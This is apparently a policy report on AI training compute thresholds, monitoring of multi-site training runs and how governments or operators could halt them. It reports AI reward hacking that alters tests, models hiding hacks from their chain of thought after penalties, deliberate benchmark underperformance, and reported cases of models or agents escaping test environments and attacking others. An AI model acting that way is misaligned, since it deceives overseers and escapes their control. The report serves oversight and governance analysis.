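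One objection to compute thresholds is that algorithms improve. The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that smaller models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues reply that a threshold should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than every model above a fixed level of ability. They note that the Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, and they recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that it covers fewer models.

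Even a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would soon cover more than 20 models. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to exceed it was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, and extrapolation gives about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above the current EU threshold by the end of 2028. A threshold that rises with the largest runs would keep the list short, but a regulator would then need another way to notice a model that reached last year's best performance with a tenth of the compute.

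Another objection concerns the compute used when people run a model. A model can produce a longer chain of reasoning, or generate a hundred answers and pick the best, without changing its training compute. Erben and colleagues consider this a matter for those who deploy the model, and would count such computation only when it is part of training. That is a sensible accounting rule, but it does not answer the objection, because two models with identical training totals can differ greatly in what they can do if one user can run a thousand times more compute per question.

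Distillation and post-training weaken the link further. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Developers now also rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and reasoning training, and existing rules often leave these out. The Commission's guidelines count some of this compute, but not the compute of a distilled model's parent.

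Erben and colleagues concede that compute thresholds would fail completely if developers kept reusing old base models and improved them through post-training that used little compute. In 2025 they saw no sign of this. Post-training has since become a bigger source of gains, which makes the concern more pressing, but large-scale reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute, which a threshold can capture. Distillation is a harder problem because it can transfer abilities with little compute.

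Google made a similar criticism when it declined to give Stanford its compute figures, saying that cumulative compute may be "an increasingly flawed proxy" for capability or risk. The criticism is reasonable, but it also suits Google, which prefers not to publish the figures.

The alternatives also have problems. Benchmarks measure abilities more directly, but only after training, and a developer can make a model underperform on purpose. A cost threshold could apply before training, and Erben and colleagues put the cost equivalent of 10^25 FLOP at roughly $7 million. But regulators would have to decide whether salaries and failed experiments count, and keep adjusting the threshold because the same money buys about 35% more compute each year.

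## What developers and outside evaluators can see during a run

Training compute is only a rough guide to a model's abilities, but developers can get better evidence before a run ends. During training, engineers monitor the loss, check the hardware and test checkpoints. Outsiders see almost none of this unless the developer gives them access.

### Curves and logs

The most basic instrument is the loss curve. On a healthy run, the loss falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly, with small ups and downs because each batch contains different text. Engineers compare the curve with predictions from smaller trial runs. They also measure the loss on text held out of training, because a model can lower its training loss by memorising.

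Another curve shows the size of the gradient, known as the gradient norm:

norm = √(a_1² + a_2² + … + a_N²)

where a_1 to a_N are the gradient's entries, one per weight. A sudden jump in the norm or the loss can come from an odd batch of text, a learning rate that is too high or a faulty chip. Developers often limit the damage by clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a set limit. If the limit is 1 and the norm is 8, the software divides every entry by 8. The norm after clipping would hide the jump, so engineers need to record it before clipping.

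Averages across pods can hide a fault in one of them. Suppose the loss is 2.0 on nine pods and a fault raises it to 2.5 on the tenth. The average rises only to 2.05, which is easy to mistake for noise, but the tenth pod's own curve shows the fault clearly. Step times can also hide a slow pod, because in synchronous training all pods finish each step together, so the others look just as slow. To find the slow pod, engineers have to measure how long each one computed before it began to wait.

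Ten Ironwood pods have 23,040 hosts, each with its own logs. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Google's error checks were relatively simple to build because the Pathways controller has an overview of the whole run. The records of a multi-site run can therefore be kept together. A developer that runs one process per host needs separate software to collect the logs and match them up by step.

Decoupled DiLoCo makes it harder to monitor a run as a whole. The learners regularly report their progress to the syncer, but these reports don't include their loss or the state of their chips. A run with eight learners also produces eight loss curves, each from a slightly different model. The syncer merges weights without training on any text, so it has no loss curve, and the developer has to test the merged model separately.

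### Tests on checkpoints

A falling loss does not show whether a model can find security flaws or help someone make a weapon. To find out, the developer copies the weights from a checkpoint to other chips and runs tests there while training continues.

Tests in the middle of a run tend to underestimate the finished model. A pre-training checkpoint can continue a text but has not learned to follow instructions, so it may fail a task it has the knowledge to solve. Evaluators therefore first give it worked examples or a short round of fine-tuning, as part of what they call elicitation. Developers also usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, which reduces the loss further. An evaluator can allow for this by briefly training a copy of the checkpoint with a falling learning rate and testing the copy.

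In synchronous training, every pod holds the same weights, so an evaluator can test any copy. With loosely coupled learners, no single copy contains every learner's latest updates. The syncer's copy is the natural one to test because it combines the learners' updates, but it is always slightly out of date. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the syncer updates the model's fragments in turn. With 24 fragments and one updated per step, the oldest part of the merged model is about 24 steps old, or two minutes if a step takes 5 seconds. In the original DiLoCo, which exchanges updates every 500 steps, the lag can reach about 42 minutes at the same step time.

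Such delays hardly matter for a test that takes hours or days, but testing the wrong copy of the model could matter more. If a learner drops out for a day and an evaluator then tests its last checkpoint, the results describe a model that is behind the rest of the run. Evaluators should record which copy they tested and at which step.

### Silent data corruption

Test results mean little if the chips have been calculating wrongly. Jouppi and colleagues trace silent data corruption to marginal defects, which slip through the factory's tests or develop as the silicon ages. The harm from one wrong bit depends on its position. A BF16 number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. If the stored number is 0.5, then

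- flipping the lowest fraction bit gives 0.5039, a change of 0.8%
- flipping the highest exponent bit gives about 1.7 × 10^38.

A large error in the gradients can ruin a training step and is easy to notice, while a small one looks like ordinary noise. In synchronous training, averaging the gradients can spread either kind of error to every pod within a single step.

Google expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two, according to its 2023 report on the first Gemini models. On earlier runs like these, engineers could need many hours to find the faulty machine. They had to stop training while they searched, then repeat many steps that might have been corrupt.

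For Gemini 2.5, Google automated the search:

1. The software flags a step whose metrics look suspicious.
2. The system immediately repeats the step.
3. The software compares checksums of each chip's intermediate results. A checksum is a short number calculated from a block of data, and almost any change in the data alters it.
4. The mismatches lead to the chip where the error began, and the system excludes it from the job.

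Repeating a training step to check a machine for faults takes a few minutes. The check works only if a healthy machine produces exactly the same bits each time, which is hard to achieve because rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. Google requires strict repeatability from its training systems so that it can run this check. Outside evaluators could also use this repeatability to check a developer's claims about a run.

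The Gemini Team reports that the system repeated about 0.25% of all steps and that 6% of these repeats confirmed hardware corruption, or about one step in 6,700. At that rate, a 100-day run with five-second steps would have about 1.7 million steps, 4,300 repeats and 260 confirmed corruptions, or two to three corruptions a day. That is far more than one every week or two, but the figures are not directly comparable because the runs differed in size, one bad chip can spoil several steps, and a more sensitive detector finds more errors.

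The false alarms waste little time, since repeating 0.25% of the steps takes roughly 0.25% of the training time. It is harder to know how many errors go undetected. The 6% is the share of alarms that were real, not the share of corrupt steps that Google caught. A small error may leave the metrics looking normal and never trigger a repeat. A chip that makes the same mistake every time would also produce matching checksums when it repeats the step.

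Earlier TPUs relied on software for these checks, but Ironwood adds two in hardware. Its matrix units have a built-in self-test, which Google runs in the factory, before a chip enters service and again during operation. A test with known answers can expose a fault that produces the same wrong result every time, which repeating the calculation would miss.

The other addition is a replay unit for the vector unit, the part of the chip that handles most operations other than matrix multiplication. It uses otherwise idle moments to repeat a random sample of operations on a neighbouring part of the circuit and compare the results. Jouppi and colleagues report that these checks do not slow the chip and have found defective chips that passed every other test. Google then uses the optical switches to take those chips out of production.

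Random sampling works best on faults that recur. If the unit repeated 1% of operations, its chance of catching a fault that had corrupted k of them would be

1 − 0.99^k

or 1% after one error, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. Jouppi and colleagues describe this continuous check only for the vector unit. The matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic in training, have the self-test but apparently no equivalent.

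### Errors in the reward

These checks show whether the chips carried out the program correctly, but they cannot detect a mistake in the program itself. If a developer's software rewards the wrong behaviour, the checksums will still match as long as the chips work correctly.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. One such sign is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut, such as altering the tests for a program instead of fixing the program. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

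Despite the title, the accident did not happen in Argon's own training. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the relevant passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which describes a small run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of that run:

- words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent
- signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%
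- the share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the grading process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it rests on one comparison between small runs.

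An engineer who followed only the count of suspicious words would have seen an improvement while the model's behaviour was getting worse. Google found this pattern when it analysed the existing run to estimate how training affected written reasoning. Dragan and Popa use it to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

This error could have happened just as easily on a single pod, but splitting the work across pods can make such errors harder to find. A reviewer needs the model's attempts and a record of exactly what the grading software received, and the generators and graders may be at different sites.

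Other developers have also accidentally graded the chain of thought (CoT) while training larger models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this affected about 8% of the training episodes of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and was at least the company's second such incident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes a similar case, apparently at OpenAI, in which the developer built an automatic detector and ran it over past training runs. The developer concluded that the accident was unlikely to have substantially affected how well people could monitor the models.

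An error that affects 8% of episodes is not hard to find if someone looks at the right records. A reviewer who opened 50 random episodes and checked what the grading software had received would have a chance of

1 − 0.92^50 ≈ 98%

of seeing at least one example. If the error occurred only in certain kinds of task, the reviewer would need to sample each kind separately. No such check is possible if the developer keeps the scores but discards the grader's inputs.

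### How often developers test during training

Leading developers have published safety frameworks in which they promise to test models for dangerous abilities and to strengthen safeguards when those abilities reach certain levels. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* describes protocols for detecting these levels "throughout the model lifecycle". That phrase covers training but does not by itself determine when a test is due.

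The companies' first frameworks set intervals for testing models. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 required tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and also every three months. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 used a twofold increase, and Google's of May 2024 aimed for a sixfold one. All three companies have since revised their frameworks, so these intervals may not reflect their current commitments. When a developer adds pods, training compute grows faster, so tests tied to compute come sooner, while tests tied to time stay on the same schedule.

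A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 136 days on one Ironwood pod and, at best, 13.6 days on ten. In this example, the model is tested each time the training compute used quadruples, ignoring any gains from better algorithms.

| Compute at the test | On one pod | On ten pods |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | Day 2 | After 5 hours |
| 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Day 9 | After 20 hours |
| 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Day 34 | Day 3 |
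| 10^26 FLOP | Day 136 | Day 14 |

With ten pods instead of one, the number of tests stays the same, but the longest gap between them shrinks from 102 days to about ten days. If the evaluators need five days for a test and training continues meanwhile, the single pod completes another 4% of the run before the results arrive, while the ten pods complete 37%. If tests were instead scheduled every three months, the single-pod run would get one test during training and the ten-pod run would get none.

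Faster testing helps only up to a point, because software can run many benchmarks in hours but studies with human participants take much longer. Testing at fixed multiples of compute also leaves a large gap at the end of a run, since the last fourfold increase covers three quarters of the total compute. A developer could add tests in that stretch, spaced evenly by compute, or pause training until the results are in.

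### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Most people learn about a training run only after it has ended, and token counts in the news are of little help in estimating how much compute it used. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk praises Google Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that, two weeks after its launch, the model had processed 100 trillion tokens through Google's APIs, which customers' software uses to access it. Those tokens come from use of the finished model, not from its training data, so the figure cannot serve as D in the training-compute formula 6ND.

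Google's report on Argon covers independent external testing for cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such tests can show what a model is able to do, but a tester who can only send it questions cannot see the machines, data or grading used to train it.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

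OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

It is unclear whether either arrangement includes live training runs or infrastructure logs. Employee-like access could include both, but companies also restrict what their own employees can open. At OpenAI the answer depends on the scope agreed with each assessor. An evaluator who wanted to follow a multi-pod run would need several kinds of records, which may be in different places:

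| Record | Use to an evaluator | Where it is likely to be |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and gradient norms for each pod | Noticing faults and unexplained changes | With the controller or the separate learners |
| Checkpoints | Testing the model's abilities | In storage at one or more sites |
| Attempts and the grader's inputs | Finding errors in the reward | With the generators and graders |
| Self-test and replay results | Finding faulty chips | With the owner of the chips |
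| Slices used and their hours | Estimating the training compute | With the scheduler or compute provider |

Access to the developer may not be enough for the last two. For example, Anthropic has agreed to use Google's TPUs, and Google may hold hardware records that Anthropic cannot see. METR's access to Anthropic would not automatically extend to those records.

Redactions could also affect these records more than others, because companies may treat the numbers of chips and sites as confidential, as Google does with its training compute. A redacted report could then describe a model's abilities in detail but omit the figures readers need to check the size of the run.

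Embedded evaluators can raise a concern with the developer's staff on the day they notice it, whether or not they publish it. A public report on a two-week run might not appear until the run was over, even without a delay.

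## Pausing or stopping a run that spans several sites

An evaluator who finds a serious problem during a run can report it, but someone who controls the machines has to act. That person can pause the run, roll it back to an earlier checkpoint, end it, or try to prevent anyone from resuming it. The last is by far the hardest when several sites hold copies of the model.

### Four kinds of intervention

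To pause a run, the operator stops the training steps and keeps everything needed to continue. The software should save a checkpoint before stopping, or the run loses the steps since the previous checkpoint. For a trillion-parameter model, saving 12 terabytes takes about a minute and a half at 1 terabit per second, the storage speed in Google Cloud's 199-pod demonstration. Google already offers automatic pausing for Spot TPUs, cheaper chips that it can take back at short notice. Google says Pathways saves the chips' state when the notice arrives and resumes the job once machines are available.

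Rolling back means replacing the current weights with older ones, for example because a faulty reward has shaped the last week of training. The developer must have kept a checkpoint from before the fault. One checkpoint a day for 100 days would fill 1.2 petabytes. The developer must also roll back all copies of the model together. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a learner that was offline during the rollback could return with the newer weights, and the syncer might then merge some of the discarded training back into the model.

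To end a run, the operator has to cancel the job in the scheduler, or in each site's scheduler if the sites have their own, and release the chips. Killing individual processes is not enough, because the software is designed to restart them. In the small test where Google's engineers killed one worker, they had set the cluster to restart a slice's failed workers up to 20 times, and then the whole job up to 20 times.

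Making sure that nobody can resume the run means removing every copy from which training could continue. The weights alone are enough, since a developer can rebuild the optimiser's running averages with some loss of progress. At two bytes per number, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. In a multi-site run, there may be copies in:

- the memory of the chips and hosts in every pod
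- checkpoint storage and backups at each site
- the syncer, if the run has one
- pods that generate attempts for reinforcement learning
- machines on which evaluators test checkpoints.

An inspector can watch the operator delete every known copy of the weights but cannot prove that no other copy exists. Encryption helps if the developer uses it from the start, because destroying the keys makes every encrypted copy useless at once. However, the chips need the decrypted weights during training. Withholding the pods may be more practical, since further large-scale training takes thousands of chips. That would not prevent someone from running the existing model, which takes far fewer.

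### When one site drops out

Suppose a run uses eight equal sites and an authority cuts off one of them. If the run is strictly synchronous, the other seven stall, and after a timeout every process exits. Even then, the stop may be short, because the operator can restart from the latest checkpoint with the remaining seven sites.

With slice elasticity, the software makes that change itself. A setting in Google's MaxText software determines the minimum number of slices needed to continue training. By default, MaxText requires all of them, so the run waits for any missing slice. If the developer sets a lower minimum, the run continues with fewer slices.

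Decoupled DiLoCo needs even less, because its syncer can work with a quorum of one learner. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports the system's uptime under simulated chip failures, meaning the share of time in which at least part of the system is taking training steps:

| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism without elasticity | 72% | 27% | 18% |
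| Elastic data parallelism | 88% | 59% | 42% |
| 2 learners | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| 4 learners | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| 8 learners | 100% | 100% | 99% |

In simulation, a system with eight learners and 2.4 million chips loses a fifth of its useful computing time to failures but almost never stops completely. The simulation covers random chip failures, whereas a deliberate shutdown would remove a whole site at once. If that site also housed part of the syncer, the disruption could be greater than in the simulation. Otherwise, losing one of eight equal learners would leave 87.5% of the compute, so 80 remaining days of training would become about 91.

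An authority that wanted to stop such a run from outside would therefore have to shut down all eight sites. If it had a 90% chance of succeeding at each one, independently of the others, its chance of stopping the run would be

0.9^8 ≈ 43%

Cutting the links between sites would do little to disrupt training in the short term. In the original DiLoCo experiments, the model was only slightly worse when the learners exchanged results every 1,000 steps. At five seconds per step, that is every 83 minutes, so the learners could probably lose contact for an hour with little harm to the model.

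If a developer required all slices, or a quorum of all eight learners, for training to continue, any site could halt the run by withdrawing. But ordinary failures would halt it too, and the faster learners would have to wait for the slowest. The operator could also change the setting back at any time.

### Stopping the whole run centrally

The company that operates the run has a much easier task. If one controller directs all the pods, the company can stop that controller. Decoupled DiLoCo has a separate controller for each learner and another for the syncer, so a run with eight learners has nine controllers.

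Shutting down only the syncer would not stop the training. The learners never wait for it, so they would continue as eight separate models. However, the syncer sends the learners a count of the steps the whole run has completed, and in the published algorithm a learner stops when this count passes the planned total. An operator could in principle use the count to end training early at every connected site, but a disconnected learner would not receive it and would keep training.

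The scheduler is a more reliable way to stop a run, because it can withdraw the chips regardless of what the training software is doing. Staff at each site can also cut the power. Both methods work however far apart the pods are, but only if the company is willing to use them.

### Does training across sites weaken the off switch?

Kryś and colleagues warn that distributed and decentralised training could both erode "shutdownability", the ability to shut down the training or use of a dangerous model. Their argument has roughly these steps:

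1. Governments may need to shut down a model that is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, or that people are misusing.
2. They can do so at present because large-scale AI work needs specialised chips, which usually stand in large data centres that few organisations can afford.
3. Low-communication methods make it possible to train a model on many people's machines without a central coordinator. If some machines drop out, the others reorganise and continue.
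4. Such a network has no single point at which a government could intervene, and no obvious organisation that is accountable for it.
5. Training of this kind could therefore leave governments without a practical way to shut a model down.

The argument is sound for fully decentralised training, though no such run has come near the frontier. It does not apply to a multi-pod run under one company, where the fourth step fails because a government knows whom to order and the company can comply. Kryś and colleagues' detailed discussion of shutdown covers only decentralised runs.

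Spreading a run over several sites makes it harder to shut down if the company refuses to stop it. An authority could force a single-site run to stop by seizing one building. A run with eight sites and a quorum of one can continue on any single site, so the authority would need to take control of all eight, perhaps in several countries. Multi-site training therefore makes governments more dependent on the company's cooperation.

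OpenAI paused its own training twice in 2026. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the August pause came after an unreleased model escaped from its isolated test environment. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also cited early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity risk.

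The August pause was only partial. According to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It then resumed some of this work but kept its largest planned run on hold. It also introduced monitoring that should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity and uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors.

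Yonhap's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced another pause in late September. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI apparently did not announce the restart until 23 October, the date given in Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

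These pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop frontier training and resume it later. They are weaker evidence about multi-site training, because it is unclear how many sites the runs used. They also show how little outsiders can verify, since ten Ironwood pods could have completed an entire 10^26 FLOP run in the 22 days between the restart and the announcement.

### Who can order a halt

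Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act to demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model and request measures from its provider. Those measures can include reducing a serious systemic risk, or restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Under Article 101, a provider that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

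None of these articles expressly mentions stopping a training run. Article 2(8) also generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, although providers still have to notify the Commission of very large models in advance. To reduce risk, the Commission might be able to demand a pause in further training of a model already on the market, but its power to stop the training of an entirely new model is doubtful.

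The Commission's AI Office has already used its power to request information. It sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents hacked outside organisations, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's blog post *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to those incidents.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the resulting arrangement as a licensing system in practice. The department's action concerned released models, not training. Export controls might also reach a training run that sends weights from an American site to a foreign one, but they are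 less suited to a run that stays inside the country.

Courts are another possible route. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Bot Mutiny, that motion was still pending in mid-November.

Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. It alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July and attacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not discover this until days later. No court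 had ruled on the claims by 13 November.

Such an order would bind the companies themselves, so it could in principle cover all their sites. The companies would probably dispute whether a California statute reaches training in other states or abroad. The judge would also have to define what counts as a new model, since a developer could keep training an old one and claim to be complying.

Companies that want to pause together face a different legal risk. Bot Mutiny mentions another lawsuit, reported by CBS News, that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Whatever its merits, the suit gives companies a reason to seek government approval before coordinating a pause.

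National borders limit all these powers. Suppose a company based in country A has three learners there and five in country B, all equally fast. Country A can order the company to stop all eight and punish the managers if they refuse. Country B can close the five sites on its territory, but the run continues in country A at 37.5% of its former speed. If the company rents the pods, country B may be able to act only against the data centre's owner, who might not know which run the machines were part of.

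### Preparing to halt before an emergency

A government that waits for an emergency to prepare may lack both the legal power and the technical means to stop a run. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure to halt frontier AI development on demand. It argues that people should support building this capacity even if they see no need for a halt now.

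California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have required a small part of such a system. Before training a covered model, developers would have needed the ability to shut it down promptly. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to shut down the machines their customers were using.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded the measures that a coordinated international halt might need. "High" readiness means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" that the measure needs significant further work, and "low" that it lacks even a working prototype. These are some of the measures that matter most for a multi-site run:

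| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking shipments of AI chips | High |
| Inspecting data centres periodically | High |
| Monitoring or restricting chips at the data-centre level | High |
| Concentrating chips in declared data centres | Medium |
| Protecting model weights from theft or leaks | Medium |
| Monitoring or restricting chips through their own hardware | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting use through software | Low |

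The grades suggest that governments could already shut down a known data centre but are less able to find every site in time or control what happens to the weights afterwards. Barnett and colleagues call their grades preliminary, but they conclude that governments must build the necessary systems in advance and should start tracking chips soon.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. At 40% of its peak speed, one Ironwood pod reaches the lower limit in about 20 minutes and the upper one in 33 hours, so inspectors would have to detect a violation quickly.

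The treaty would also ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip with a BF16 peak of about 989 teraFLOP/s, so the limit is roughly seven Ironwood chips. Every TPU pod, and even a single rack, would have to be in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need ongoing physical access to the chips.

Scher and colleagues want a global agreement because they expect a halt in one country to delay development only briefly. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between only the United States and China might last a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. These are rough guesses, but they illustrate how governments could stop one multi-site run without stopping the development of similar models.

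The draft has serious drawbacks. Its supporters acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, could expose sensitive information and currently lacks political support. Barnett and colleagues also concede that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI development. The case for an off switch is more controversial than *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests, because whoever controls the switch could use it to suppress competitors or harmless research.

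A developer could prepare to halt its own runs without waiting for a treaty. It could keep a current list of sites and weight copies, decide which employees may stop a run, and practise stopping all the learners at once. Google has published detailed tests of how training survives failures, but there seems to be no comparable public test of whether an operator can stop every site and keep them all stopped.

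## Rules for sites and the records of cloud providers

An authority can inspect or close a site only if it knows the site exists. Governments have therefore considered registers of large computing clusters, which would show them where a large training run could happen. They could also learn about runs from compute providers, companies that own accelerators and rent them out, because a provider knows who rented its chips and for how long.

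### Finding large runs through large sites

Frontier training uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest runs in 2025 needed well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. A site of that size needs a grid connection, permits, cooling equipment and many thousands of chips. A register of all sites above some capacity would give a government a fairly short list of places to look.

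President Biden's Executive Order 14110 turned this idea into a reporting duty. Companies that acquired, developed or possessed a large-scale computing cluster had to tell the government where it was and how much computing power it had. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a cluster had to meet three conditions:

- its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter"
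- data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them, directly or through one another
- its theoretical maximum speed was 10^20 operations per second.

About 24 TPU v5p pods or 4.7 Ironwood pods would reach that speed in BF16, but the order did not specify a number format. At peak FP8 speed, 2.4 Ironwood pods would reach the limit, and at peak FP4 speed, a single TPU 8t pod would exceed it.

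In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. It kept the limit of 10^20 operations per second, raised the networking speed to 300 gigabits per second and did not repeat the single-data-centre condition. The department seems never to have issued a final version, before or after the order was revoked. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 also used 10^20 operations per second without requiring a single location.

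The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues sets a far lower limit and would require owners to register any cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by a fast enough network, or work together on one job.

| Definition | Minimum speed (operations per second) | What connects the machines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 | One data centre and a network above 100 gigabits per second | Revoked |
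| SB 1047 | 10^20 | A network above 100 gigabits per second | Vetoed |
| Commerce Department's proposal of 2024 | 10^20 | A network above 300 gigabits per second | Apparently never final |
| Treaty proposal | 1.6 × 10^16 | Same place, a network above 25 gigabits per second, or joint work | Proposal |

### One run at two sites

Suppose a developer trains a model on ten Ironwood pods, six at site A and four at site B. The pods exchange gradients at every step and reach 40% of their peak speed. The run takes 13.6 days.

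| | Site A | Site B | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pods | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Peak speed (BF16) | 1.28 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 2.13 × 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Cluster under the 2023 order | Yes | No | No, because it has two locations |
| Training compute | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |

The register would contain site A but not site B. An official who calculated the run's size from the register would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well below California's threshold, even though the run reached it. A lower limit would add site B, but the official would still not know that the two sites were training the same model, because a register lists machines and not the jobs that connect them, which can change from day to day.

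Leaving out the single-location condition solves the problem only if the sites still meet the networking condition. In Google's four-region test of Decoupled DiLoCo, the links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, far below every networking speed in the table of definitions. The treaty's third condition, joint work on one job, would cover such a run, but an inspector would first have to know that the sites were working together.

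Networking speed is an awkward measure even within one site. Four v5p chips share a host, which has 200 gigabits per second of data-centre bandwidth (50 per chip). If "machine" means a host, neighbouring v5p pods would form one cluster under the 2023 order but not under the 2024 proposal. An Ironwood host has 400 gigabits per second and would meet both networking thresholds.

### Customer identity and chip-hours

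Compute providers have records about jobs as well as machines. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that they follow rules similar to those for banks, which must verify who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. The rules would apply to customers who use enough compute to develop a frontier model.

Egan and Heim see an advantage in rules for cloud providers over controls on chip sales, because a provider can limit a customer's compute and withdraw access at any time, whereas a government has little control over a chip after its sale. They want the American government to set an adjustable threshold so that the rules do not affect ordinary customers, and to seek similar rules abroad so that customers cannot avoid them by moving to a foreign provider.

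Two American proposals would have required computing providers to identify certain customers, but neither became law. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. That rule does not seem to have been finalized. SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to record the identity and business purpose of any customer who used enough compute to train a covered model.

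To identify a customer properly, a provider needs to know who owns the customer and who will use the chips, because a laboratory may rent them through a subsidiary or a reseller. Large providers already know much of this about their biggest customers, because contracts for whole pods take months to negotiate.

Chip-hours are easier to report, since providers bill for them. An Ironwood chip at 40% of its peak speed performs

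2.307 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP per hour

so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3 million chip-hours and one of 10^26 FLOP about 30 million. The provider may not know the actual utilisation, but it can calculate a ceiling. At full BF16 speed, 30 million chip-hours could amount to at most 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate says nothing about how much of that work was training, because the customer may have used some of the chips to run a finished model.

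### Recognising training from usage patterns

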